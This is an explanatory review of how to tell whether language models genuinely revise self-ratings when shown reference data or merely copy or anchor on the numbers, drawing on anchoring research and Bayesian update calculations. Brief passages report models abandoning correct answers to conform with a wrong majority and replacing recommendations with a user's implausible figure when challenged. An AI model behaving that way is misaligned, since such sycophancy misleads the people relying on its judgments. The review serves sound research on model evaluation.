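# Telling genuine belief revision from reference-number copying in language model self-reports

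## Why a changed self-rating does not show a changed belief

A self-rating is a number a large language model gives when a researcher asks it to describe itself, such as how often it answers a certain kind of question correctly, or how altruistic or cautious it is. In some experiments, the researcher then shows the model data, such as the average for similar models or the model's own measured success rate, and asks again.

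Suppose a model first rates its accuracy on a set of questions at 80%. A researcher then shows it a reference value of 60%, and the model revises its rating to 62%. The model may have learned something about itself. Or it may have copied the reference value from the prompt with a small adjustment, while everything else it would say or do about its accuracy stays the same. We can't tell which happened from the ratings alone.

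Researchers have good reason to show models such data, because self-ratings are often wrong. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared how altruistic 24 models rated themselves with how they chose. Each model rated itself on 15 statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and Andric rescaled the mean to run from 0 to 100%. Each model also responded three times to 17 scenarios that offered a selfish and a generous option, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. On average, the models' self-rating was 77.5%, and they picked the generous option 65.6% of the time. For 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating was more than five points higher than the share of generous choices. Grok 4 Fast had a self-rating of 89% but chose the generous option 56% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B underrated itself, with a self-rating of 45% and generous choices 62% of the time.

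Andric did not show the models their results. The natural follow-up is to show Grok 4 Fast its 56% and ask it to rate itself again. If models could absorb such figures, their self-descriptions would become a better guide to their conduct. But the 77.5% is a rescaled questionnaire mean, while the 65.6% is a share of forced choices, made under prompts that asked the model to advise a friend. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 is therefore not a prediction that the model will recommend the generous option in 77.5% of cases. If the model lowers its number after seeing the measured share, it may only be switching to the scale the researcher intended.

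The gap also appears for traits other than altruism. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote questionnaire items about behaviors specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' output. Across five traits, the mean correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity, and its interval still included zero. Models' self-descriptions may be largely generic, in which case a reference value could correct much in them.

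### Six explanations of the change

The drop from 80% to 62% has at least six possible explanations, and several can operate at once.

- A warranted update is the revision that the evidence justifies, given the first rating and how much stood behind it. It would look like a drop that grows with the number of questions behind the 60%, and that also appears in the model's forecast for the next 50 questions.
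- In number copying, the model gives the reference value, or a number near it, and nothing else about its answers changes. It would look like a model that rates itself at 62% and still forecasts 40 correct answers out of 50.
- In anchoring, the number pulls the underlying estimate further than its value as evidence warrants. It would look like a lower forecast as well as a lower rating, with a similar pull from a 60 that has nothing to do with accuracy.
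- Compliance is a change that the model makes because the prompt suggests that the researcher expects one. It would look like a drop that also occurs when the researcher shows no figure and merely asks whether the model wants to reconsider.
- A scale shift is a change in how the model uses the percentage scale, with no change in what it would predict about itself. It would look like lower ratings for other models too, and an unchanged forecast of 40 out of 50.
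- Chance variation is the difference that two askings produce anyway. It would look like rises and falls of the same size in a control run where the model saw nothing between the ratings.

Warranted updating, copying, anchoring, compliance and scale shift can all move a model's self-rating toward the reference value it is shown. An experiment in which every model moves toward that value therefore rules out little besides chance. A larger move is not better evidence of learning, because a model that copies moves all the way to the reference value, which is further than a model with good grounds for its first rating should move.

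Economists face the same problem with people. In an information provision experiment, the researcher measures a belief, supplies a fact such as the inflation rate, and measures the belief again. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys this literature and treats experimenter demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants, as a confound that the design has to handle. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart's earlier working paper also names numerical anchoring on the supplied information as a confound. When the information is a number, a changed answer from a person or a model may therefore reflect compliance or anchoring rather than learning.

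Chance deserves more attention than it usually gets, because language models produce their answers by lottery. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that any confidence a model reports is one of several it could have reported, each with its own probability. The network computes a score $x_k$ for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities:

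$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The user sets the temperature $T$. A low value puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high value spreads it across more tokens. The same model can therefore give 80% consistently at a low temperature and vary its rating at a high one, even though what it has learned about itself hasn't changed.

Reasoning also adds variation to a model's ratings. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates from each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. A model that reasons again before revising its rating may therefore give a different number even if the reference value has no influence on it.

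Selecting models for their unusually high first ratings makes this problem worse, because their second ratings will be lower on average even if nothing happens in between. This is regression toward the mean, and when the reference value is below the first rating, it looks exactly like a response to the data.

### What "belief" can mean for a language model

Testing whether a belief has changed requires a definition of "belief" that is separate from the rating. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the dispositionalist account from philosophy to AI agents built on language models. On this account, to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. A working definition for experiments on self-ratings is that a belief is a state that shows up in many of the model's answers and decisions and responds to evidence. A model that believes it gets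 about 60% of these questions right should say so when asked for a percentage. It should also forecast about 30 correct answers out of 50, refuse an even-money bet that it will get at least 35, and raise its forecast if a new batch of results is much better.

Smolin and Wilder turned the part about answers and decisions into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment scored higher. For every case they collected 16 separate outputs, among them a stated probability, verbal ratings, bets at various odds and plain yes-or-no decisions. They then asked whether a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, one per case, could account for all 16. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed

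$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $a_j$ is the decision, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted for each type of question, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The condition on $\beta_j$ means that a higher degree of belief always makes the matching action more likely. Without some such restriction the test would be empty, since a single real number can encode any behaviour at all if the decoding rule is free.

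The hidden number predicted unseen outputs well for the most capable models, ranking cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models did much worse on both measures. So a number that a strong model states can be a good measurement of something that also guides its decisions. But the cases all concerned the outside world, so the result may not hold for what models say about themselves, where Contreras found very little connection between report and conduct.

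Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a related test of stated probabilities. If a stated probability is the model's real belief, it should contain everything the model knows about the outcome that bears on its decision. An observer who has that probability should therefore not be able to predict the outcome any better by also seeing the decision. They tested this on medical diagnosis, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. The decisions did carry extra information about the diagnosis, but for the strongest models the discrepancy was small.

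Responsiveness to evidence needs its own test because two states can give the same answer now and different answers later. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a belief, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They told models about a coin either by listing 64 tosses or by stating how many had come up heads. They then picked cases where the two formats produced estimates within 0.02 of each other and added the same 16 new tosses to both. An ideal reasoner would treat the list and the count as the same evidence, but in four of six models the count-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the list-based one. In a fifth model, the list-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the count-based one. Likewise, a revised rating of 62% does not show whether it is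 firm or would change sharply with the next piece of data.

Models can also change their confidence in response to irrelevant material, which departs from the Bayesian standard. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models showed high confidence when the prompt contained true supporting evidence, responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and lost confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. A change in confidence after a model reads something therefore does not by itself show that the model weighed what it read.

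Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as a "degree of belief". Keeling and Street hold that scientists who attribute degrees of belief to models mean it literally, that the existence of such states is plausible but unproven, and that the usual ways of measuring them may fail to track them even if they exist. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more willing to attribute beliefs to some models. In their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The states of a model trained purely to predict text function properly when they match the text, whether or not the text is true, so such a model generally has no beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new function, and a model trained this way might well have beliefs.

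They also propose a measure. Ask "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probability the model gives to all ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and to all ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and take

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

as the strength of its belief in $p$. Keeling and Street doubt that this kind of step is safe, since the probabilities attach to pieces of text and not to propositions. Experiments on self-ratings can proceed without a verdict. They need only the predictive sense of "belief", and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still withhold the word.

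The choice of measurement matters because a model's stated answers can differ from the probabilities it assigns to the next word. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability that a fair die lands on a given face, and separately had them complete the sentence "The die lands on face". The stated answers were almost always correct. The completions favoured face 1, and in an equal choice between lettered options they favoured A even more strongly. But when the prompt added partial information, such as that the result was even, the completions reflected it better than the stated answers did. These results are not enough to treat the completions as the model's true belief and dismiss its stated answers.

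Those models were from early 2024, but Li and colleagues found a similar split in small models in 2026. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of heads on the next toss followed a written-out record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it exactly, but followed a stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. The model's explicit estimate followed the stated rate and hardly responded to the record (slope 0.02). Because a reference value is a stated rate, in a model like this it could be expected to change the self-rating and leave the prediction of actual outcomes almost unchanged, which is the pattern that characterizes number copying. In larger models the explicit estimate also followed the record, with slopes of 0.59 to 0.97 in two of them, so the split is not a fixed property of language models.

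A before-and-after experiment can allow for this by measuring more than the rating. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) records the model's choice between two opposed statements, its degree of agreement from 0 to 100, and its behaviour, so researchers can compare changes in the rating with changes in behaviour.

### Three kinds of data

How much a reference number should change a model's self-rating depends on what the number describes. A population average, such as the 65.6% across Andric's 24 models, is evidence about one model only to the extent that the model resembles the others and lacks better evidence about itself. A model's own record, such as the 56% for Grok 4 Fast, bears directly on its rating if the record measures the quality being rated and rests on enough trials. Numbers that describe neither the population nor the model, such as a page number,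 a random draw, or the count of files in a folder, carry no information about that quality and should not change the rating.

The same "60" can appear in a prompt in any of these roles, which makes the comparison between them informative. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a version of it for factual questions. The models see a number that is either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5, and the prompt presents it either as informative or as irrelevant. For each presentation the pull is

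$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high number}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low number})}{\ln(\text{high number}) - \ln(\text{low number})}$$

A number's pull on the model's estimate is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves in full proportion to it. The informative number's pull minus the irrelevant number's pull measures how far the model discriminates between sources. This difference does not measure accuracy, since a model that already has the right answer may reasonably ignore both numbers.

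One of the best-known findings in psychology is that people fail to ignore irrelevant numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Subjects who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and subjects who saw 65 gave 45%. A 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in the estimates, a ratio of 0.36, although everyone had watched the number come up at random. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

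Tversky and Kahneman thought this happens because people start from the number and adjust too little. They found the same pattern when the starting point came from the subjects' own work. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave 512, presumably because the first few multiplications yield a smaller number. The correct answer is 40,320. If something similar holds for language models, a first rating that remains in the conversation is also an anchor, and the revised rating could be pulled toward both it and the reference value.

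Psychologists still disagree about what an anchor changes. According to one theory, it changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the thing being judged, which would make much of anchoring a scale shift. *Anchoring without scale distortion* describes an experiment that is hard to reconcile with this theory. Twelve questions about other values on the same scale came between each anchor and the estimate. The value people had considered immediately before the estimate had little effect, but the original anchor still influenced it. Anchoring that changes the estimate itself can also change decisions, and economists have deliberately used anchors to shift people's beliefs and observe what they then do. If a language model's revision also changed its forecasts and choices, that would therefore be evidence against number copying and scale shift, but it would not yet distinguish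 a warranted update from anchoring.

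## How strongly numbers in a prompt pull language models

Psychologists usually measure anchoring with an index that Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). One group of people considers a low number before estimating a quantity, and another group considers a high number. The anchoring index is

$$AI = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

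Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate its accuracy 100 times after showing it the number 40, and 100 times after showing it 80. If the median ratings are 58% and 70%, the index is (70 − 58) / (80 − 40) = 0.30. An index of 0 means no pull and 1 means full pull, as with the logarithmic version in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, uses Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index of about 0.49 as the human benchmark, meaning that people's estimates moved about half as far as the anchors did. The benchmark varies with the questions. The wheel-of-fortune experiment gives 0.36, and *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6. The benchmark also depends on the anchors. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) follows Jacowitz and Kahneman in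 placing them near the 15th and 85th percentiles, which keeps them within the range of plausible answers. An extreme anchor can give a low index simply because the shift in estimates is divided by a large distance between anchors.

The benchmark applies to numbers that people have just considered, and may not extend to every number in view. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* notes that a 2008 paper reported anchoring on numbers merely present in the surroundings, but that a much larger replication of one of its studies found no effect.

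### Expert hints

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a forecasting game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday afternoon. Each prompt included a background hint, usually a relevant fact such as last Sunday's temperature. Some prompts also included a low number and others a high one, and each model answered every version 30 times. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

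In twelve of the questions, the added numbers were forecasts by people Lou and Sun describe as experts, and the models followed these closely. On one temperature question, the two forecasts were 16 degrees apart and GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart. On two other questions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each gave answers that differed by exactly the gap between the forecasts (150,000 on one and 800,505 on the other). The simplest explanation is that the models repeated the forecast every time.

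This doesn't show that the models were irrational. An expert's forecast and last week's highest share price are both evidence about the answer, and a sensible forecaster would give each some weight. A model that repeats one person's forecast to the last digit gives it all the weight, but the experiment didn't establish how much weight would have been right.

Later experiments found anchoring in many more models, with large differences between them. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. In their anchoring test, a manager decides what percentage of a resource to allocate. One version of the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than an arbitrary figure, such as 87%. They found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models.

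*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found that most models had an anchoring index within or above the human range, though larger models were less biased than small ones and reasoning models were the least biased. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that anchoring also affects models in simulated price negotiations. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured a median shift of about 7 percentage points in six small open models, compared with 20 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment on people. That comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a single question and the model figure from many.

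### Confidence protects against anchoring, accuracy does not

An average index does not predict which of a model's answers a number will move. To find a predictor, Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, put a sentence like "The slot machine stopped on 64" before each of 50 factual questions, such as how old Gandhi was when he died. Another version of the prompt gave a higher number, in this case 79. The slot machine's number is a decoy value, meaning it carries no information about the quantity in question.

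Owusu and Feldman did not sample answers. They computed the probability that the model gave to each of nine candidate answers, with and without the slot machine, and measured the change as the total variation distance

$$TVD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \left| P(y_i \mid \text{no anchor}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchor}) \right|$$

where $y_i$ is a candidate answer. A distance of 0.10 means that 10% of the probability moved to different answers. They defined the model's certainty as the highest probability it gave to any candidate without an anchor, and its accuracy as the closeness of its average estimate to the truth.

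Models resisted the slot machine's anchor more when they were more certain. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with a drop of about 0.04 in the distance. The effect was modest, but it also appeared when Owusu and Feldman repeated the analysis with 99 questions. Accuracy made no detectable difference once they controlled for certainty. Jacowitz and Kahneman had likewise found stronger anchoring in less confident people.

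The six models were versions of Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion). Each family contributed a base model trained only to predict text, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two base models, certainty barely predicted resistance, but the relation was much stronger in the models with further training. This difference is partly because the two base models express confidence on different scales. Within the Llama base model, certainty clearly predicted resistance, and the Qwen base model showed a weaker sign of the same relation.

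High numbers also had more influence than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, a high number raised the average estimate in 78 to 86% of cases, while a low number lowered it in 50 to 64%. Much of the change after a low number was therefore a general disturbance of the model's answers rather than a pull toward the number.

If self-ratings behave the same way, a model that is confident in a mistaken rating of its own accuracy will barely respond to a correct reference value, and a model that is unsure of an accurate rating will follow a false reference value. The size of the revision would then mainly reflect how firmly the model held its first rating, and would be weak evidence of whether that rating was wrong. A reference value 20 points above the first rating might also produce a larger revision than one 20 points below it, even if both deserve the same weight. Owusu and Feldman tested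 only small models on factual questions, so these predictions still need to be tested on self-ratings.

### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose's results show how much anchoring can depend on what a model already knows. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for general-knowledge quantities and for invented ones, such as figures for commodities that do not exist. Each condition produced 150 to 160 usable answers.

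On the general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0, so the anchor had no effect on the model's answer. On the invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially returned the anchor as its estimate. The human benchmark of 0.49 is about halfway between these results.

As Bose points out, we would expect an index near 1 from a sensible reasoner as well as from an extremely biased one. If someone asks for the price of an imaginary metal and the only number in the prompt is 340, the model has no basis for any other estimate. The model also does not seem to have copied every number it was given. In 3 to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, it did not use an implausibly small anchor and instead gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

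Telling the model that the number was random would not fully resolve the ambiguity. A model that knows nothing about a quantity has no better answer to give than the random number, and a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore every number, so neither kind of question can distinguish bias from good judgment.

Questions on which the model has partial knowledge can help distinguish belief revision from number copying. Suppose a model estimates that a small town has between 20,000 and 40,000 inhabitants. If the prompt mentions that a random number generator produced 70,000, the estimate should not change. If the prompt instead cites a recent local survey that counted 38,000, the estimate should rise by an amount that depends on the quality of the survey and the model's prior knowledge. Bose's design allows for questions with graded knowledge, but the published experiments do not include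 them.

The lack of such questions is a growing problem because current models know the answers to so many factual questions. In November 2026, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reported results for several recent models on 50 factual questions. When the prompt attributed the number to a random generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and Sonnet's was not reliably above zero. The index for gpt-oss-120B was 0.039, close to Bose's zero. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an index of 0.946, so its estimates shifted almost as much as the numbers did, even though the prompt said the numbers were random.

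In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions correctly, so the study treated their anchoring results as descriptive only. Their resistance to anchoring on such questions is weak evidence of how they would respond when uncertain about a quantity.

A model's rating of its own accuracy probably falls between a known fact and an invented quantity, and it may be weakly held. The model cannot have memorized its accuracy on questions that someone wrote last week, but it may have relevant information, such as how hard the questions are or how well similar models tend to do on the subject. So neither an index of 0 on general knowledge nor an index near 1 on invented quantities shows whether a model will copy a decoy value when it rates itself.

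Researchers can estimate how stable a given self-rating is by asking for the first rating many times in separate conversations, or by computing the probability of each possible rating if the model's developer makes those probabilities available. If the rating is 80% almost every time, Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that a decoy value will have little influence. If the ratings range from 60% to 90%, a strong pull is more likely, but a large revision toward a real success rate would also be more reasonable.

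### Do models merely recognize the experiment?

The training data of language models contain many descriptions of the classic anchoring experiments and their results. A model might therefore recognize the set-up and produce the result it associates with those experiments, much as a psychology student could imitate a biased subject.

Bose's benchmark tests for this in two ways. First, it compares prompts that name the effect being studied with prompts that don't. In the named condition, the prompt might tell the model that it is taking part in a study on anchoring bias. In the unnamed condition, the same task appears as a routine estimation exercise. If an effect appears only when the prompt names it, the model is probably responding to the name. Second, the benchmark compares the textbook version of each task with a version that has the same structure but invented content. An effect that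 relies on memorized material should shrink when the content is new.

Language models may conform more when they recognize a well-known experiment. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors have given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B followed the wrong majority in 83% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment, and in none when it didn't. In its written answers in the named condition, it stated the correct line and then gave the majority's answer instead. When the prompt named the experiment but used invented content, it conformed in 39% of trials. Llama 3.3 70B gave an even clearer sign of memorization. When the prompt named the experiment and instructed it to be agreeable, it conformed in 46% of trials on the textbook task but only 4% on the invented one.

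Anchoring did not follow this pattern. For invented quantities, the index was 0.95 when the prompt did not mention anchoring and 1.01 when it did. For known facts, it was 0 either way. A model acting out the textbook result should have shown at least some anchoring on the textbook questions once the prompt named the effect. Recognition therefore explains little of the anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, the only model Bose tested for it. Switching from textbook to invented content removes both the model's familiarity with the question and its knowledge of the answer, so the comparison between named and unnamed prompts is the cleaner evidence. Bose has not yet tested prompts that name the wrong effect, such as describing a conformity task as a study of anchoring.

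*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran 12 classic studies, including Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring study, with ten recent models as participants. The models recognized most of the studies but often failed to reproduce the human results. Paraphrasing the tasks or removing identifying details changed the score for agreement with human findings by at most 5.2 percentage points. That figure combines all 12 studies, so the change for anchoring alone may differ.

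Self-rating experiments aren't based on a famous study with a known answer, but a model can still recognize the format. A prompt that shows a rating, then a statistic, then asks for another rating looks like a test of whether the model will update. Bose's comparison is easy to adapt to this case. One prompt says that the researcher is studying how models respond to feedback, and another presents the same figures as part of a routine report. If the model revises its rating only under the first prompt, compliance is a better explanation than anchoring or learning.

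### Anchoring in ratings

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a factual answer, whereas a self-rating is a judgment on a bounded scale. The closest experiments test models that grade text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. A second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4 without saying so in the prompt.

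Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included this history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, changing by only 0.01. The share of Claude's scores at or above the acceptance threshold fell by 22 percentage points, a substantial effect given that the model had the whole text to judge.

But the scores did not always follow the size of the number. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave the leading digit 5 a probability of 93% when the prompt contained no history. When the prompt included a prior score, the model gave nearly all the probability to the digit 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of a low prior score seems to have been enough to cause the shift.

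The anchoring index cannot detect such an effect, because it compares only a high number with a low one. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores while grading a summary, its scores no longer depended on the value of the prior score (the slope was −0.007), so an index would have been about zero. But the scores were still 0.46 points lower than without any history. In a self-rating experiment, reference values of 60 and 70 might likewise lower the revised rating by the same amount. The model would then seem to have ignored them unless the experiment included a condition without a reference value.

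Kapetanovic and colleagues' results have two limits as evidence of bias. First, the prompt with the prior score also added an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole change. Second, an earlier grader's low score, if genuine, would be some reason to read a text more critically. The prompt was the models' only evidence that the score was genuine, but they had no reason to doubt it.

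Asking a second time can make a model more likely to change its answer. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" once often caused Claude to replace its recommended price with one the user had suggested, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously. A before-and-after self-rating experiment always asks twice, so a reference value could have a stronger pull than a single-question anchoring test would predict.

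### Attempts to reduce the pull

Researchers who study self-ratings want a model's own record to change its rating, so a useful remedy has to reduce the influence of decoy numbers without weakening the model's response to real evidence. Most experiments have tested only whether the decoys' influence shrinks.

Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt: asking the model to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the hint, or to reflect on its answer and correct it. None made a clear difference on the questions with expert forecasts. On the temperature question where GPT-4o's answers had been 15.3 degrees apart, telling it to ignore the forecast left them 15.6 degrees apart. Showing both forecasts at once worked better. GPT-4's answer was then very close to the one it gave without forecasts if the two forecasts lay on either side of that answer, but well away from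 it if both lay on the same side. So the high and low numbers can offset each other, but the model still uses them.

Results were mixed for a newer model, GPT-4.1. When Kapetanovic and colleagues asked the model to analyze the summary criterion by criterion before scoring, the total effect of the history grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. With the warning to disregard prior scores, the effect was 0.46 points. But the same warning helped when the model sorted commercial messages into three categories. A wrong label in the ordinary prompt reduced accuracy from 76% to 68%, while accuracy was 74% under the warning, with or without a wrong label. Researchers therefore need to test whether an instruction to ignore a number works on their particular task.

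Another idea is to ask for several estimates instead of one, so that the model might consider answers further from the anchor. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* asked models for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thought it was, and took the weighted average. The index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B, which had been copying the numbers, but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120B, which had hardly reacted to them. The drop in Qwen3-8B doesn't necessarily mean that the model thought about the question differently. If a model lists the random number as one of its five estimates and adds four others, the average will move away from that number anyway.

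The same study tried to make copying harder by changing the response scale. Four models solved probability problems and answered either on a scale from 0 to 100 or on an unusual one, such as 0 to 13. When the problems stated their figures as percentages, 31% of responses on the 100-point scale contained an estimate that repeated one of those figures, compared with 0.8% on the 13-point scale. But the average error grew by almost 7 percentage points, and there was no reliable change in how often the answers, converted back to percentages, landed close to a figure from the problem. A model asked to rate itself out of 13 after seeing a success rate of 60% could still copy that rate by converting it to 7.8.

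Other researchers are looking for the source of anchoring inside the network, as in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which could eventually allow more targeted remedies. For now, a model's own capability and knowledge seem to reduce anchoring more dependably. Larger models and reasoning models have generally shown less of it, and firm knowledge of the answer can remove it altogether. Self-ratings may still be anchored, because even a very capable model may have little firm knowledge of the right rating.

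## How far the evidence should move the rating

A high anchoring index shows that the reference value moved the rating a long way, but not that the rating moved too far. To judge that, a researcher needs to know the warranted update. The researcher can calculate this before the experiment, using the first rating, how firmly the model holds it, and the amount of data behind the reference value.

### The calculation for a success rate

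Suppose again that a model rates its accuracy at 80%. To revise that rating with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in response to data, we also need a measure of how firm the rating is. We can conveniently express this as a number of past trials. If the rating is as firm as it would be after the model had answered 20 questions and got 16 right, we can write the model's belief as Beta(16, 4), a distribution over possible success rates with a mean of 16/20, or 80%. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024), which models how language models learn from examples in a prompt, also treats the sum of the two Beta parameters as the size of an earlier sample.

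New results add to these counts, so after $k$ correct answers in $n$ trials, Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a + k$, $b + n - k$).

- An own record of 6 correct out of 10 gives Beta(22, 8), so the warranted rating is 22/30, or 73.3%.
- An own record of 120 correct out of 200 gives Beta(136, 84), so the warranted rating is 136/220, or 61.8%.

Both records show a success rate of 60%, so a model that copies the rate says 60% both times.

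In general, if the first rating is $m_0$, its firmness is $n_0$ trials, and the record shows a success rate of $x$ over $n$ trials, the warranted rating is

$$m_1 = m_0 + w\,(x - m_0), \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + n_0}$$

The update weight $w$ is the share of the distance to the reference value that the revised rating covers. It is 10/30 = 0.33 for the short record and 200/220 = 0.91 for the long one. The calculation assumes that the questions in the record are independent and of the kind the model is rating itself on. Two hundred near-copies of one question should get much less weight.

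Some self-ratings are not success rates, such as a mean score on a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. If the uncertainty is roughly normal (bell-shaped), the weight is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + s^2}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the model's belief about its score and $s$ is the standard error of the reference value. Take a first rating of 5.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a measured score of 4.8 with a standard error of 0.3. The weight is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64, and the warranted rating is about 5.1.

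### A strong pull can be correct

Suppose a researcher shows one group of runs a record of 100 correct out of 200, and another group 140 out of 200. A model that starts from Beta(16, 4) and follows Bayes' rule will answer 52.7% and 70.9%. Its anchoring index is 18.2/20 = 0.91, almost twice the human benchmark of 0.49, even though the model is unbiased. With records of only 10 trials, an index of 0.49 would be too high, because Bayes' rule would give the record a weight of 0.33.

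The weight should change with the size of the sample, the reliability of the source, and the relevance of the data to the model. Whether it does is a better test for bias than the size of the index. The table compares three ways of responding to sample size, all starting from 80%.

| Own record | Warranted weight | Warranted rating | Copying the rate | Always moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
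| 6 of 10 | 0.33 | 73.3% | 60% | 70% |
| 30 of 50 | 0.71 | 65.7% | 60% | 70% |
| 120 of 200 | 0.91 | 61.8% | 60% | 70% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.98 | 60.4% | 60% | 70% |

Copying is much easier to detect with short records. With 10 trials, the copier is 13.3 points away from the warranted rating, but with 200 trials it is only 1.8 points away, a gap small enough for rounding to hide. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence values stated by chat models without reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. A chat model that arrived at 61.8% would probably say 60%, just as a copier would. After 6 out of 10, the chat model would probably say 75%.

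The same formula also gives a test that doesn't require knowing the firmness in advance. Solving it for $n_0$ gives

$$n_0 = \frac{n(1 - w)}{w}$$

If a model revises correctly, its ratings imply the same firmness, here 20, in every row of the table. A copier's ratings imply a firmness of 0. The ratings of a model that always moves halfway imply 10, 50, 200 and 1,000, as if it had held its first rating more firmly whenever the record was longer. A researcher can therefore estimate firmness from the short record and use it to predict the response to a longer one. With long records, however, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the revised rating. With 200 trials, a revised rating one point higher or lower would change the implied firmness from 20 to about 33 or 8.

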